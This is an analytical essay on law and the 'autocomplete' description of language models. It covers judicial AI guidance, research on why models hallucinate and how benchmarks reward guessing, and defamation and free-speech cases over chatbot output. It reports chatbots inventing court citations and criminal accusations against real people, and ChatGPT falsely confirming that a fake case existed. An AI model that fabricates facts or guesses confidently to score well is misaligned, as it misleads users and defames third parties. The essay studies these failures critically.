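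The October 2025 guidance was still the latest a year later, when Sir Colin Birss, the lead judge for AI, issued the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. Under the statement, AI may support judges but may not determine outcomes or replace a judge's reasoning, assessment of evidence or discretion, as reported in Scottish Legal News' *England: Judiciary sets out safeguards for use of AI*. The responsible judge must review, verify and approve every output. Rose (2026), in *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use*, describes pilots that measured how reliably the tools did tasks such as summarising, transcribing and building chronologies, and how much human checking they needed. Measuring reliability on each task is a much better basis for a rule than a general description of how the models produce words.

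### The American Bar Association's opinion

American lawyers received similar advice in July 2024, when the American Bar Association (ABA), the country's main lawyers' organisation, issued Formal Opinion 512. The ABA's ethics committee wrote that generative AI tools cannot understand the meaning of the text they produce, which is close to Emily Bender and Alexander Koller's position on language models. The duties in the opinion are not based on that claim. Robinson+Cole's *American Bar Association Issues Formal Opinion on Use of Generative AI Tools* lists them as competence, confidentiality, communication with clients, bringing only claims with merit, candour towards the court, supervision and reasonable fees.

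These duties all come from professional rules that are older than ChatGPT. The committee applied the rules to a new tool and said that how much a lawyer must check depends on the tool and the task. A lawyer who believes that models understand language would owe the same duties. The committee also said that rapid change will probably make updated guidance necessary, according to 2Civility's *Breaking Down the ABA's Guidance on Using Generative AI in Legal Practice*.

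### A judge who drew the opposite conclusion

Two months before the ABA's opinion, an American judge used the same premise as a reason to consult language models. In *James Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Company* (Branch, 2024), a landscaper was sued for negligently installing a ground-level trampoline in a client's garden. His insurer refused to defend him, arguing that the accident did not arise from "landscaping". The federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit ruled for the insurer.

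Judge Kevin Newsom joined that ruling in full but added a separate opinion, which Bradley Arant Boult Cummings describes in *Using ChatGPT to Interpret Insurance Policies?*. American judges often have to decide what a word means to ordinary people, and they usually consult dictionaries. Newsom proposed that they might also consult language models. Models learn from an enormous amount of text that uses words in everyday ways, so their answers might show what people normally mean by "landscaping". He offered this as one aid among several and acknowledged that models make things up and miss the speech of people who write little online. Policyholder Pulse's *AI and Insurance Policy Interpretation After Snell v. United Specialty* quotes his later statement that "it would be myopic to ignore them".

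The Victorian judges and Newsom agreed that the models learn statistical patterns in text, but they took opposite attitudes because they had different tasks in mind. A summary of how people use a word could be valuable, as a dictionary is, even if it came from a pure autocomplete program that cannot reason. In an example collected by the Victorian Law Reform Commission, a Dutch judge used ChatGPT to find the average price of electricity and the lifespan of solar panels. The premise gives much less support to that use, because common usage is no guide to either figure.

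James Grimmelmann, Benjamin Sobel and David Stein replied to Newsom and others with similar ideas in *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026). They argue that the published experiments were unreliable because their results were brittle and could depend on arbitrary choices. They also argue that nobody has shown that a model's answer measures ordinary meaning. Neither training on a large body of text nor a fluent explanation establishes that it does.

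The second objection is more serious, because better engineering could make answers consistent without making them a measure of usage. After post-training, a commercial chatbot's answer about what "landscaping" covers does not measure how often people use the word for trampolines. Newsom's argument would work better for a base model, or for a simple search of the text. The autocomplete description misled Newsom, who was sympathetic to the technology, because it leaves out the later stages of training.

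The concurrence has no binding force, and the result in *Snell* would have been the same without it.

### Whether the duties needed the description

Courts had good reason to require checking even without a theory of how language models work, because lawyers were already filing citations to cases that did not exist. The duty to take responsibility for a filing depends even less on whether AI output counts as reasoning, since a person who signs a court document vouches for it whether the draft came from a chatbot, a junior colleague or a form book.

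Courts disagree about disclosure. The Victorian Law Reform Commission found that 68 per cent of surveyed lawyers favoured compulsory disclosure in litigation, but it recommended against a general rule for written arguments. AI is now part of common products such as Word and Google, so people may not know they have used it, and a declaration that nearly everyone makes tells the judge little. The Supreme Court's representatives said it matters whether the arguments are accurate and helpful, not how someone drafted them. Neither the Commission nor the Court's representatives referred to prediction in these arguments.

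The case for disclosure is stronger for evidence. In October 2026 the Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil courts in England and Wales, recommended that people declare any use of AI in preparing witness statements and expert reports, according to Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use" to court* (2026). A witness statement should contain what the witness remembers, in their own words, and the Victorian report warns that suggested wording can "infect recollection". More capable models increase that danger because their suggestions are more persuasive, so a rule that relied on AI being a poor reasoner would protect witnesses less as the danger grew.

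Courts can also set different rules for the same technology. New South Wales tells its judges not to use generative AI even to edit or proofread a judgment, while Victoria allows proofreading. Their courts differ over how much risk to accept and how judges should work.

At least one Victorian rule does depend on a fact about the software. Court users may not rely on one AI tool to confirm what another has produced, a restriction the Commission took from Singapore, but they may check a passage against original source material held inside an AI tool. The rule separates tools that show the user the actual judgment from tools that only generate a statement that it exists. Both kinds may use a next-token predictor, so the Court could not have used that description to distinguish them.

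The ban on AI decisions is the only rule whose basis changed, and the change made it stronger. Under the 2024 wording, a litigant could have argued that a system which did reason was fit to decide cases. That argument has no basis under the 2026 ban, although the Court promised to review its guidelines as technology and its own experience change. The Commission went further and suggested a possible exception. Victoria might one day consider AI-assisted online resolution of some disputes, perhaps small civil claims, if developers sufficiently reduce inaccuracy, bias and opacity. Courts could test a system's accuracy and bias on real cases, but to decide whether it met the 2024 condition, they would first have had to settle what counts as reasoning.

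## Invented facts and citations

The case for calling language models autocomplete is strongest when they fabricate, because a false sentence can be as plausible as a true one. Their fabrications include invented citations, which courts now tell lawyers to check for. In the early years of ChatGPT, experts disagreed about whether developers could ever fix this problem.

### Incurable, or solved by 2025

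Emily Bender told the Associated Press in 2023 that fabrication was not fixable, because the technology did not suit the uses companies proposed for it. That November, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) gave a mathematical argument that a model that predicts text well should fabricate even under ideal conditions. In 2024, Scientific American published Lauren Leffer's article "AI Chatbots Will Never Stop Hallucinating", and Xu and colleagues also argued that fabrication was inevitable.

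Two heads of AI companies expected the opposite in June 2023. Sam Altman of OpenAI said that within a year and a half or two years the problem would be much less severe and people would no longer be discussing it. Mustafa Suleyman, who then ran the start-up Inflection AI, predicted that fabrication would largely disappear by 2025.

### How a good predictor comes to state falsehoods

Adam Kalai, a researcher at OpenAI, asked DeepSeek-V3 for his birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July (or 7 March, depending on how the date is read), 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains such errors by comparing the task of writing statements with the task of sorting them into true and false.

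In the sorting test, half the items are valid statements drawn from the training text and half are false statements picked at random. Any language model can take this test. It accepts a statement if it gives that statement a probability above a cut-off, which is 1 divided by the number of possible false statements. Kalai and colleagues prove that

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here err is the share of the model's output that is false, and err_iiv (for "Is-It-Valid") is the share of the sorting test it gets wrong. |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and false statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, which here means the difference between the total probability of statements above the cut-off under the model and their total probability in the training text.

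Suppose there are 10 valid statements and 1,000 false ones, so the cut-off is 0.001. The model wrongly accepts 100 of the false statements. Each of these has a probability above 0.001, so together they make up more than 10 per cent of the model's output. The model also wrongly rejects valid statements that make up 10 per cent of the training text. If the model is calibrated, 10 per cent of its output must also fall below the cut-off. Each valid statement below the cut-off has a probability of at most 0.001, so the 10 valid statements can account for at most 1 percentage point of that output. False statements account for at least the other 9. The model therefore produces false statements at least 19 per cent of the time, although it got only 10 per cent of the sorting test wrong.

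Pretraining tends to keep the gap δ small, because a network that put too much or too little probability above the cut-off could reduce its average penalty by rescaling its probabilities.

Some facts follow no pattern that a network could learn. A model can't work out a person's birthday from their name, so the date must have appeared in its training text. Einstein's birthday appears there many times, but a less famous person's may appear only in one obituary, or not at all. Kalai and colleagues estimate how many such facts are missing by using the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once, a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20 of the 100 birds in a birdwatcher's notebook belong to species seen only once, the chance that the next bird is a new species is about 20 per cent. Likewise, if 20 per cent of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a base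 model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong.

The exact bound, which holds with at least 99 per cent probability, is

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where sr is the share of facts seen once, min|E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, and N is the number of training examples. For birthdays there are 364 wrong answers. With a billion examples, the two middle terms together take only about 1 percentage point off the 20.

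Other errors occur because the model is poorly suited to the task. DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" when asked ten times to count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which it receives as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled out the word in its chain of thought and correctly counted one D.

The proof does not depend on next-token prediction, so a model that produced whole paragraphs at once and fitted the same text equally well would be subject to the same bound. In a paragraph headed "Not merely autocomplete", Kalai and colleagues observe that a human speaker also produces one word at a time. People who explain fabrication by autocomplete are right if they blame the training objective, but not if they blame the word-by-word output.

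Kalai and colleagues write that fabrication is inevitable "only for base models", and they describe a simple system that never fabricates. It answers a fixed set of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator and says "I don't know" to everything else. The bound allows this because the system is badly calibrated as a model of ordinary text. Post-training can move an assistant in the same direction, because the objective is no longer only to match the training text.

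### A test on which guessing pays

Post-training has not removed the problem, and Kalai and colleagues attribute much of it to how developers measure progress. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose two models take a 100-question test and can each answer 60 questions correctly. On the other 40, each can narrow the choice to four equally likely answers. One model answers "I don't know" to all 40. The other guesses and gets 10 right and 30 wrong, on average.

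| Scoring of a wrong answer | Honest model | Guessing model |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 60 | 70 |
| Minus 1 point | 60 | 40 |
| Minus 9 points | 60 | −200 |

Under the usual scoring, the model that guesses ranks higher than the one that admits ignorance, even though it knows no more and has made 30 false statements. Even guessing a birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, has a higher expected score than saying "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". On the tenth, that response could still score lower than an answer containing fabrications.

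"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes adding an instruction to each test question to answer only if the model's confidence exceeds a threshold t. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points. A model with confidence p then expects p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) points from answering, which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point when t is 0.5 and 9 points when t is 0.9.

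The arithmetic is sound, but it doesn't show how much real fabrication comes from scoring. The argument also shifts some responsibility from AI companies, one of which employs three of the four authors, to the people who run leaderboards. But a developer can penalise wrong answers in its own training, however leaderboards score them.

### Invented cases in court

The best-known early example is *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a passenger sued an airline over a knee injury. His lawyers filed a brief that cited decisions ChatGPT had invented. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and the chatbot had replied that it was. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000. Damien Charlotin's public database of court decisions, *AI Hallucination Cases*, dates the ruling to 22 June 2023. Language models have also invented claims about people, such as the accusation of embezzlement that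 led to the defamation case *Walters v. OpenAI*.

The programmer Simon Willison (2025) recalled hoping that publicity about the first case would "inoculate" lawyers against repeating the mistake. By May 2025 the database held 116 cases from 12 countries, 20 of them from that month. It held 712 by late December, about 90 per cent of them decided that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). The legal software company Vaquill (2026) reported 2,184 cases as of 10 October 2026, including 1,492 in the United States.

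Charlotin's database collects decisions in which a court dealt with AI fabrications, usually fake citations. It leaves out the larger number of fake citations that no court has discussed, according to Charlotin's own description, reproduced in beSpacific's *AI Hallucination Cases*. The count also rises when more lawyers use chatbots and when judges get better at spotting fakes. It therefore shows that the problem has spread in the courts, but not whether models fabricate more or less often than they did in 2023.

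Legal publishers tried to solve the problem with tools that retrieve relevant documents from a legal database and then have a language model answer from them. Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford tested such products in *Hallucination-Free?* (2025) and found fabrication rates of 17 to 33 per cent, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). GPT-4 did worse without the publishers' databases. The researchers also counted answers that cited a real source for a claim it did not support. Retrieval alone does not prevent that error, because the model can misread a genuine judgment. The tested tools are more than two years old, so the rates are poor evidence about current products.

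Kalai and colleagues add that search doesn't remove the incentive to guess. If the search finds nothing useful, a model trained on ordinary scoring still does better by inventing an answer than by giving none.

### How often current models guess

The most direct measure of guessing comes from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall in fields such as law, health, business and software, which an independent firm runs. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct:

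incorrect / (incorrect + partial answers + not attempted).

The calculation leaves out correct answers, so a rate of 50 per cent means that when a model failed to give the right answer, it gave a wrong one half the time. It does not mean that half of everything the model wrote was false.

The rates differ widely among leading models. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives a rate of 59 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55 per cent for its cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. The firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives 4 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11 per cent for Gemini 4 Carbon and 50 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so readers can estimate what each model did with 100 questions.

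| Model | Correct | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 | 50% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 12 | 9 | about 57% |

Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest generally available model, has the highest rate in the table because it had few questions left to decline. It made fewer false statements than Opus and answered far more questions correctly than either Gemini model. Someone checking a drug dose might still prefer Argon, which was wrong only twice. A low rate does not show that a model knows much, since the small model LFM3-1.7B had a rate of 8 per cent.

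The measured rate varies with the model's reasoning effort and the version of the test. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate was 11 per cent at high reasoning effort but 4 per cent at medium. According to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Argon scored 15 per cent on the previous version of the test, before the firm removed questions that had become too easy.

### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

A model can also answer a question correctly on one attempt and get it wrong on another. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 136 sets of four closely related questions for *Humanity's First Exam*. The questions are easy for people, such as counting the mugs in a photograph that have no steam rising from them. They asked 18 models each question six times. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent of the questions correctly on a single try, but their average chance of answering all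 four questions in a set correctly four times each was 85.8 per cent.

If the errors had fallen at random, that chance would have been only about 60 per cent, because small error rates compound over 16 answers. But the errors were clustered. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong on every try, and half from questions it sometimes got right. The questions were also unusually hard for machines, because Kelly and colleagues kept only those that at least one earlier model had got wrong.

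Misreading images accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, so most were not fabrications. In another 8 per cent, the model gave the textbook answer to a well-known riddle whose key detail had changed, or accepted a false premise. The autocomplete framing predicts these errors better than the others, because the familiar answer is the likely continuation of a familiar question. People make them too. When the researchers asked four people about an event that had never happened, three named a real treaty.

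GPT-6.2 Astra had the best consistency score, 92.4 per cent, but on AA-Omniscience it guessed more often than any other model whose rate Artificial Analysis reported alongside it. A model can evidently be reliable on questions it can answer and still guess at those it can't.

### What consumers may expect

On 1 July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, proposed a policy statement on "the suppression of accuracy" in AI systems. The law firm ZwillGen summarises and criticises it in *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026). The FTC reasons that AI companies lead people to expect the best output their systems can give, and that consumers mostly accept answers without checking them. A company that secretly steers its system towards a worse answer for some other purpose may therefore be deceiving them. On this view, federal law would override state laws that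 require such steering. The FTC excuses fabrications as "technological limitations" in the draft, which would not have the force of law.

ZwillGen objects that models have no natural accuracy for developers to suppress. It calls language models "probabilistic prediction engines, not truth engines" and says developers have to add accuracy through further training and controls. It also doubts that most questions have a single best answer. When it asked three chatbots to name the three most influential Americans of the twentieth century, their lists differed, though all included Franklin Roosevelt.

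The objection is right about base models, which learn falsehoods from their training text along with facts. But ZwillGen goes too far when it says that predictive models cannot assess factual certainty without additional directives. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 before reinforcement learning, which show that the probabilities it assigned to multiple-choice answers closely matched how often those answers were right. Such a model has usable information about its own uncertainty even before developers train it to say "I don't know".

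The exemption for fabrications is a bigger weakness in the draft. The law firm ZwillGen points out that developers choose when a model should guess and when it should admit uncertainty. If a company trains a model to guess because guessing scores better, the resulting falsehoods are partly the company's choice, yet the draft would treat them as a limit of the technology. The autocomplete framing appears in ZwillGen's criticism, but the firm's account doesn't show that the FTC relied on a description of word prediction.

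ZwillGen would prefer the FTC to use its existing rule that companies must have evidence for their claims. That would require some agreement on what to measure. Fortune (2026) found from archived copies that OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2 per cent, and later that day 2 per cent. Artificial Analysis put the same model at 51 per cent. These figures may all be right, since a rate that leaves out correct answers on hard questions will be much higher than one that counts every answer to ordinary requests. But consumers would get very different impressions of the product depending on which figure they saw.

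### Why the framing could not predict the rates

Someone who reasoned from next-token prediction in 2022 would have expected fluent falsehoods, including perfectly formatted citations to court cases that don't exist. That forecast was more accurate than Altman's or Suleyman's. When the AA-Omniscience benchmark first appeared in November 2025, even the best models gave only slightly more correct answers than wrong ones, according to Artificial Analysis (2025).

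The "just autocomplete" claim didn't include an estimate of how often models would invent facts. Kalai and Vempala derived a lower bound, but it depends on how many facts appear only once in the training text and applies only to calibrated models. It is little help in estimating the rate for a chatbot trained to decline questions.

The "just autocomplete" framing doesn't explain the differences between models. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that OpenAI cut its rate from 92 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 per cent with GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by 4 points. Both models are next-token predictors, as are Argon and GPT-6.2 Astra, which are at opposite ends of the range. No leading model has reached zero, so those who called fabrication incurable could still be right about general-purpose assistants, but they were wrong if they meant that developers could do little about it.

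## Defamation and free speech: are predicted words anyone's statement?

Chatbots sometimes invent crimes and attribute them to real people, who may want to sue the company behind the chatbot. If Section 230 doesn't shield the company, a court must decide whether the words are a statement and, if so, whose. The claim that a chatbot only predicts words seems to settle both questions, because if nobody meant anything, perhaps nobody stated anything. German judges dealt with a version of this argument in 2013, in a case about Google's search autocomplete.

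### Responsibility for real autocomplete

In May 2010 a businessman, R.S., found that when he typed his name into Google, the search box showed "Scientology" and "Betrug", the German word for fraud, as suggested additions. He said he had no connection with either, and that no search result indicated one. Google's program based its suggestions partly on counts of what other users had typed.

R.S. lost in two Cologne courts. The appeal judges held that the suggestions contained no statement by Google about him. In their view, a user would learn only that other people had searched for these words together, or that the words appeared on linked pages, and that was true. They saw no need for an expert survey of users because they considered themselves average users. Website Boosting reported that an appeal court in Munich had dismissed a similar suit in 2011 because the suggestions came from a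 fully automated process.

Germany's highest civil court, the Federal Court of Justice (BGH), overturned the Cologne judgment in *Google “Autocomplete”* (2013). The BGH reasoned that users expect a suggested word to relate to the name they typed, since Google designs the function to be helpful and frequent combinations often do help. Users would therefore take "R.S. Betrug" to mean that R.S. had some real connection with cheating people. Google's program, rather than an outsider, had joined the words, so the suggestion was Google's "own" content and the legal protection for services that store other people's information did not apply. The BGH also rejected the idea that Google's role was purely technical, automatic and passive.

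The BGH also limited Google's responsibility, because developing the software was lawful and checking every suggestion in advance would make the function unworkable or unreasonably difficult to run. Google had to act only once it knew of a violation, and then also had to prevent the same violation in future. The BGH sent the case back to Cologne to decide whether Google had breached this duty and owed R.S. any money. Austria's Supreme Court took the same view of autocomplete in OGH (2016), holding that a search engine operator is responsible for the algorithm it has developed.

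In 2013 nobody disputed that Google's suggestions came from statistics, or claimed that anyone at Google had meant to accuse R.S. The BGH still treated the suggestions as a statement, because German law interprets words as a reasonable audience would understand them. The American court in *Obado v. Magedson* read such suggestions much as the lower court in Cologne had. Comparing ChatGPT to autocomplete therefore supports immunity under the American ruling, but responsibility after a complaint under the BGH's.

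### A reader who knew better

One of the first American judgments on a chatbot's invented accusation, *Walters v. OpenAI*, went in OpenAI's favour. Frederick Riehl, a journalist, was researching a lawsuit that a gun rights group, the Second Amendment Foundation, had brought against Washington State's attorney general. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C.*, a law firm's summary, he pasted parts of the complaint into ChatGPT and received an accurate summary, then gave it a link to the document. ChatGPT replied that it could not open links, but after he tried repeatedly, it described a case accusing the radio host Mark Walters of embezzlement as the foundation's treasurer. Riehl sat on the foundation's board and already had a copy of the real complaint, and within about 90 minutes he knew the accusation was false.

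Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia. In May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason ruled for the company without a trial, on three grounds, each sufficient by itself:

1. The output had no defamatory meaning, because a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken it as fact. ChatGPT had told him that it could not read the document and that its knowledge stopped at a certain date. OpenAI's terms also warned of errors, and Riehl had seen ChatGPT invent things before.
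2. Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault. He offered no evidence of what a careful company would have done differently, and he did not rebut OpenAI's expert, who testified that it led the industry in reducing such errors. As a public figure, Walters also had to prove "actual malice", which means knowing that a statement is false or recklessly disregarding whether it is.
3. Walters admitted that the output had done him no harm. He could not claim punitive damages either, because he had never asked OpenAI for a retraction.

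The ABA Journal reported that Walters's lawyer had argued that a prudent person would not release a system that "makes up random false statements about others". Cason replied that a publisher is not negligent merely because it knows it can make mistakes, since otherwise OpenAI would be liable for every error, however much care it took.

Warnings mattered to the first two grounds, and Riehl's knowledge mattered a great deal to the first. Neither factor depends on how ChatGPT chooses words. A human researcher who guessed at a document's contents after telling a client he had not seen it could have raised much the same defence. The result might have been different if an employer had asked ChatGPT about Walters before hiring him and believed the answer.

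In *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, Eric Goldman thought the case was so weak that it offered only limited lessons. He noted that if standard warnings are enough to defeat a claim, suits like this one have no future. A lawyer writing for the media law blog Inforrm doubted that courts would keep giving warnings so much weight as people trust AI more. That seems right, since the first ground depends on readers doubting the answer.

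### Volokh's case against the warning

The law professor Eugene Volokh had argued two years earlier that warnings should not settle the matter. In March 2023 he asked ChatGPT about people in the news. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, it produced a claim that a public figure, R.R., had pleaded guilty to wire fraud, with an invented Reuters quotation as support. It also produced false claims that several law professors had been accused of sexual harassment.

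These answers led to Volokh's *Large Libel Models?* (2023), which examines when AI companies could be liable for what their programs write. Volokh argues that a notice about errors cannot work as a waiver of liability because, although a user might agree to put up with mistakes, R.R. never agreed to anything. He accepts that companies probably should post such notices but denies that the notices give them immunity.

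Volokh also argues that words can be defamatory even if readers know they may well be wrong. Suppose a neighbour says, "I may be wrong, but I think Jane Roe went to prison for arson." The listener may still decide not to hire Roe. A Jotwell review of Volokh's paper describes fabrications as predictions or guesses that are false "yet proffered as true". Calling an answer a prediction explains how the program produced it, but not how a reader will take it. The guilty plea and the invented Reuters quotation were both predictions, and the quotation made the plea more believable.

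Volokh's argument counts against treating a standard warning as a defence to every such claim, but it doesn't show that *Walters* was wrongly decided, because Riehl knew the true facts as well as the general risk. Volokh acknowledges that liability would have substantial drawbacks. Judges and juries without technical training would have to decide which safer designs were feasible, as they already do for cars and medicines. He discusses whether the law should change for that reason.

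### Google's AI Overviews in Munich

A German court considered similar arguments about readers in 2026, in a case about AI Overviews, the summaries that Google displays with its search results. A Munich publishing house and its subsidiary complained about searches that combined a company name with "Betrugsmasche" (scam), a word that Google's own autocomplete had suggested.

The overview began with "Yes" and described the publisher as known for dubious business practices. It listed typical features of the supposed scam and included advice for victims. The first source it cited, a law firm's warning about a different company, did not mention the publisher.

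Google argued that it was only displaying other people's information automatically, that the links showed users where the information came from, and that users knew not to trust AI blindly. On 28 May 2026 the Munich regional court rejected these arguments and ordered Google to stop making or spreading most of the disputed claims (LG München I, 2026). The judges held that the overview was Google's own statement because it answered the question in its own words, with its own structure, and connected the publisher to a business when none of the linked pages did. They added that only Google could influence the AI and its algorithms.

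The judges also rejected the argument about links, because the chance to check a claim does not normally excuse the person who makes it. German courts already apply this rule to newspaper headlines that people read without opening the paper. The judges observed that the overview would lose much of its value if users had to check every source themselves. Excluding Google from liability would also have created a practical problem, since the publisher could not sue the people who wrote the linked pages, who had never made the accusation.

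The judges compared the overview with the two older functions of a search engine, on which the BGH had already ruled.

| Function | What the user receives | Whose content it is | When Google must act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search results | Links and short extracts | The websites' | After notice of an obvious violation |
| Autocomplete | Suggested search terms | Google's | Once it knows of a violation |
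| AI Overviews, under the Munich ruling | A finished answer | Google's | At the latest after a complaint, even if the violation is not obvious |

The last entry reflects a question the judges left open, whether to require a check only after a complaint. They thought this might be reasonable but did not need to decide, because the publisher had complained by email and through Google's online form. Google could then have compared the overview with its sources, but the judges found that it had not.

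Vetrugno (2026) calls the falsehood ordinary but the theory of liability unusual in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*. The theory is less unusual given that the BGH had already treated automatically generated words as Google's own in its 2013 ruling. The main change is how far Google can rely on the limits the BGH placed on that responsibility.

The Munich decision is an interim order from a court of first instance, and Google announced in June that it would appeal, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026). Four days after the ruling, a Berlin regional court took a different view of AI search summaries. According to the law firm Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), the Berlin judges thought users understand such text as a summary of other people's websites, for which the search engine provides only the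 technical framework. That case concerned trademarks and unfair competition, so the rulings don't directly conflict. Grünecker finds the Berlin view closer to how AI search works, because the summaries draw on outside sources. That reasoning is fair for an accurate summary, but it doesn't cover an accusation that appears in none of the sources.

### A chatbot's confession in Delaware

The activist and filmmaker Robby Starbuck sued Google over 22 statements from August to October 2025. He alleged that Google's AI tools had falsely described him as a rapist, a convicted criminal and a participant in the 2021 riot at the US Capitol. Google did not argue that any of this was true. It asked a Delaware court to dismiss the case, arguing that Starbuck had not adequately alleged that other people read the statements, that Google acted with actual malice, or that he suffered damage. Judge Meghan Adams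 refused to dismiss the case on 24 July 2026.

Starbuck's evidence included chatbot responses stating that false statements about him had reached 2,843,917 users, and that the chatbot had a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives disliked. Google objected that he was calling the AI a habitual source of falsehoods while asking the court to believe these responses. Adams replied that she had to draw inferences in Starbuck's favour at this stage, and that Delaware requires only that a claim be conceivable, a lower standard than the plausibility required in federal courts. She would not rule out that Google's AI "can review and understand its own programming and design" and had reported accurately on what it found.

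Given how language models work, that possibility is remote. A model has no count of the users who received a statement unless someone connects it to such a record. A model can also describe its own workings incorrectly, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did when it explained its arithmetic. If a user presses a chatbot about bias, a confession is a likely continuation, whether or not any bias exists. The autocomplete description would have been a useful reason to doubt the evidence here.

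But Adams did not find that the confession was true, and she said the court could examine it again after discovery, when the parties exchange evidence. Starbuck also had better support for his claim. He had complained publicly since December 2023, and Google's legal department received his written notices on 31 July and 12 August 2025, before the first of the 22 statements. If those notices identified the falsehoods and reached the people who could correct them, they may show what Google knew without the chatbot's confession.

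Adams distinguished *Walters* because Cason had ruled after discovery, with evidence of the warnings Riehl received, whereas Google's warnings were not yet in evidence in Delaware. Google also accepted, for this motion only, that AI output can be defamatory, so Adams took no position on that question. Her ruling lets the case continue without holding Google liable. Starbuck dropped an earlier, similar suit against Meta, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck’s AI Defamation Suit* (2026).

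### Whether strung-together words are speech

A company may also argue that a chatbot's words are speech protected by the First Amendment to the US Constitution. Character Technologies, which runs the companion service Character.AI, did so after Megan Garcia sued it, alleging that one of its chatbots had caused her 14-year-old son to kill himself. The company's lawyer wrote that "the medium makes no difference", Courthouse News reported. The company compared her case with failed suits that blamed suicides on an Ozzy Osbourne song and the game Dungeons & Dragons.

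In May 2025 the federal judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead. She was "not prepared to hold" that the model's output "is speech at this stage", and wrote that "Defendants fail to articulate why words strung together by an LLM are speech." *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* (2025), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, reports that she allowed the company to invoke its users' right to receive speech, and criticizes her treatment of the First Amendment as confused.

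According to the National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case*, Garcia had argued that because the chatbots are machines "without sentience or cognition", the company had to show an intention behind their words. In a brief supporting her, TLPC, a technology law clinic at the University of Colorado, argued that a model produces text by applying statistical methods to training data, without human intent or expressive purpose. TLPC also pointed out that copyright law does not protect work that no human created.

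On the other side, the free speech organisation FIRE urged an early appeal, objecting in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) that Conway's question about strung-together words "presumes non-expressiveness". AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) also criticised the ruling. In *Knowing/Reckless Falsehood Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies*, Volokh writes that AI output should have as much First Amendment protection as the New York Times, although the programs don't express themselves.

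The disagreement is largely about whom free speech protects. If it protects only a speaker who means something, TLPC has a strong argument, since nobody at Character Technologies composed the messages to Garcia's son. If it also protects readers and limits what the government may suppress, the lack of a speaker matters much less. Without that broader protection, a state could forbid chatbots to criticise its governor, and people who wanted to read the criticism would have no free speech objection. The copyright comparison doesn't settle this, because copyright is meant to reward authors rather than protect the public from censorship.

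Some accounts of the order claimed more than Conway had decided. Courthouse News reported her as saying that the models are not speech, and the Tech Justice Law Project, which welcomed the ruling, wrote that the outputs were only "words strung together by probabilistic determinations" and therefore unprotected. The project itself added the reference to probability to Conway's phrase. Her ruling included a short description of how the text arises and withheld protection, but only provisionally, because the company had not yet persuaded her. The parties later settled, so no appeals court reviewed the point.

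### The same premise on both sides

In the German cases, Google's side argued that the company should not be liable because the process was automated and nobody had made a statement. In *Garcia*, the plaintiff's supporters argued that the company should have no constitutional protection because the text was generated statistically and nobody had expressed anything. Both arguments rely on the lack of an author's intention, but the first would help the company being sued and the second would hurt it.

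In *First Amendment Limits on AI Liability*, Volokh (2024) rejects both conclusions, arguing that AI output is probably protected speech but remains subject to the usual exceptions, including defamation. The Constitution likewise protects newspaper articles, but people can still sue newspapers for libel. This position is more coherent than one that settles both issues by whether the words were predicted. Courts can consider what readers understood and how careful the company was when deciding defamation claims, and what the government is trying to restrict when deciding free speech claims.

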